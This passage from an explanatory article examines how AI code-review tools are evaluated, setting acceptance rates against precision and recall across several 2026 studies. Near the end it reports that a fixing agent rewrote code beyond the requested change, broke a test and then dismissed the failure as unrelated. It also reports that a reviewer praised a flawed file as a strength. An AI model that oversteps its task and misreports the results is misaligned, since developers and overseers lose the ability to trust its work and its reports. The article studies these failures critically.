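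These figures show that developers find many of the comments worth acting on. They don't measure the reviewer's precision, because a developer may leave a real problem alone or make a needless change to satisfy a false claim. The reactions come only from people who chose to react. OpenAI's developers also often used Codex to make the changes, and Codex uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. If the two make the same mistake, the resulting change will count as a success.

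Lin and colleagues' data show how far acceptance and truth can diverge. They studied 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that had received a reply on GitHub, in 239 projects. These are the shares of all comments, calculated from the published counts:

| Developer's response | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 36.4% |
| Started a discussion | 7.3% |
| Rejected: valid, but against the developer's intentions or preferences | 23.6% |
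| Rejected: no such problem | 24.4% |
| Rejected: already dealt with, or outside the scope of the change | 8.3% |

If the developers were right, at least 60% of the comments were valid, well above the 36.4% acceptance rate. In one rejected comment, CodeRabbit asked for error handling in a function, and the developer replied that the project was a prototype and didn't need any. Comments like this are true but count as saving nothing under OpenAI's formula.

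The sample covers only 9% of the CodeRabbit comments in those projects, because the rest received no reply. GPT-5.1 assigned most of the labels, after its labels agreed well with human labels on 297 examples (Cohen's kappa of 0.74).

Acceptance rates are also hard to compare between tools. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments from three agents in Python projects. People had marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comment threads as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. About 88% of the resolved comments from Codex and Cursor concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of those from Copilot, which more often dealt with documentation or alternative approaches. Copilot's rate may therefore be higher because its requests were easier to satisfy.

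A thread's status, resolved or unresolved, doesn't prove whether anyone changed the code. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in unresolved threads, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment. The best predictor of resolution was a ready-made code suggestion, so acceptance depends partly on how much work a comment requires.

In 278,790 review conversations, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, a significantly lower rate than for human reviewers' suggestions. OpenAI's 52.7% is a looser measure because it counts any code change that addressed a comment.

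### Independent studies of pull requests

Studies of GitHub projects don't rely on vendors' own figures, but most lack ground truth. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik et al., April 2026) compared pull requests reviewed only by automated agents with those reviewed only by people. Projects merged 45.20% of the 281 agent-reviewed pull requests and 68.37% of the 1,176 human-reviewed ones. In 60.2% of the 98 agent-reviewed pull requests that projects closed without merging, fewer than about a third of the comments counted as useful signal.

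The paper's evidence doesn't establish its conclusion that noisy comments contribute substantially to abandonment. The paper measured signal only in abandoned pull requests, so merged ones may have had comments just as noisy. People may also have skipped reviewing changes they never wanted. To measure signal, the paper searched for keywords on topics such as crashes and security vulnerabilities, then checked the matches manually. A keyword count would score the false claim about the two dots in the /safedir program higher than a correct remark in plainer words, because the false claim sounds like a security warning.

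*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) examined 248,641 pull requests that AI agents had both written and reviewed. In 208,145 of them, the same product did both at least once. CodeRabbit labelled 49.0% of its comments on Copilot's pull requests as potential issues, compared with 29.9% on Codex's. The code, the projects or the reviewer's settings could explain the difference, and nobody checked whether the comments were right.

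Selvanayagam and Ghaleb recommend treating acceptance as a sign of how developers respond, not as a measure of precision. Their results also suggest caution about reusing a threshold in a different setting, since the mix of comments changed with the agent that wrote the code.

### The bugs that nobody accepts or rejects

An acceptance rate cannot reveal missed bugs, because a missed bug produces no comment. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Opus 5.5 rejected 20 patches at low effort, of which 18 were wrong, and 31 at medium effort, of which 29 were wrong. A team that saw only the rejections would notice precision rising from 90% to 94%, but not that recall had risen from 33% to 53%, or that the reviewer was still accepting 26 wrong patches at medium effort.

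The extra effort added no false alarms and cost $0.41 for each additional wrong patch caught, far less than two hours of a developer's time. Going from medium to high effort caught one more wrong patch for $2.30.

Across all nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Some of these may not be real misses, because in 32 of the 55 cases a model judged that the task might not require the tested behaviour. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a coding tool with built-in AI review.

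An AI reviewer can also praise the flaw it should have caught. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested AI reviews of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. OpenCode caught 3.9% of the flaws that people had flagged, and Claude caught 3.2%. When one file referred to a directory that didn't exist, OpenCode listed the file's folder structure as a strength.

Missed bugs matter more when people treat a clean review as proof that the code is safe. Trębacz said that people at OpenAI were already starting to rely on clean reviews in this way. The company has seen fewer merged pull requests that later needed a bug fix, but it has published no figures. This measure is more relevant to recall than acceptance is. A team could estimate recall by planting known bugs or by having experts review a random sample of the changes that the critic passed.

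### When another agent applies the fixes

OpenAI's formula assumes that a person checks each finding before acting on it. Some pipelines instead send the findings straight to an agent that edits the code. This saves checking time but removes the person who would have stopped a bad change.

Imbue, which develops a review agent called Vet, tested a pipeline in which one agent wrote a patch, a second reviewed it and a third addressed the review (*How AI code review can make correct code worse*, April 2026). In one experiment, the company selected 15 patches that already passed every test. Vet reported problems in eight of them. Six of the eight reviews asked for more tests, and the other two pointed to real faults or possible edge cases. After the fixes, one of the 15 patches no longer passed.

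One failure in 15 gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 32% for the true rate, so the result shows that this kind of damage happens but not how often. The design could also detect only harm, because a patch that already passes every test can't score higher. In Imbue's wider set of trials, the average score did not change significantly, and some reviews led to real repairs. One patch that had failed a hidden test passed it after all four versions of the fixing agent acted on the review.

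The damage didn't require a false finding. In one example, Vet correctly noted that a colour-conversion fix had no tests. Claude Sonnet, the weaker model that handled the review, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. It then dismissed the failure as unrelated. OpenAI's formula has no cost for a true comment that leads to a bad edit, so a pipeline with automatic fixes needs an additional term:

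− P(the fix breaks something) × C_breakage

This term applies to every finding the agent acts on, and it counts most against nitpicks, which have little benefit to offset it.

Longer reviews made the problem worse for Sonnet. It changed an average of 46 lines when given full explanations and 19 when given only summaries, while the stronger Claude Opus changed 11 and 9, respectively. On one Ansible task, Sonnet changed four lines after receiving the summary, and its score stayed at 16 of 17 tests. After receiving the full review, it changed 113 lines across eight files, and its score fell to 8.

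Imbue then tried softer wordings, telling the fixing agent to address issues only when it was confident or to skip any it couldn't fix safely. All of them reduced Sonnet's unnecessary changes and eliminated its worst failures, while Opus behaved much as before. The instruction sets a second threshold, for fixing an issue rather than reporting it. A skipped issue may still be a real bug, so Imbue recommends that people review the ones the agent skips.
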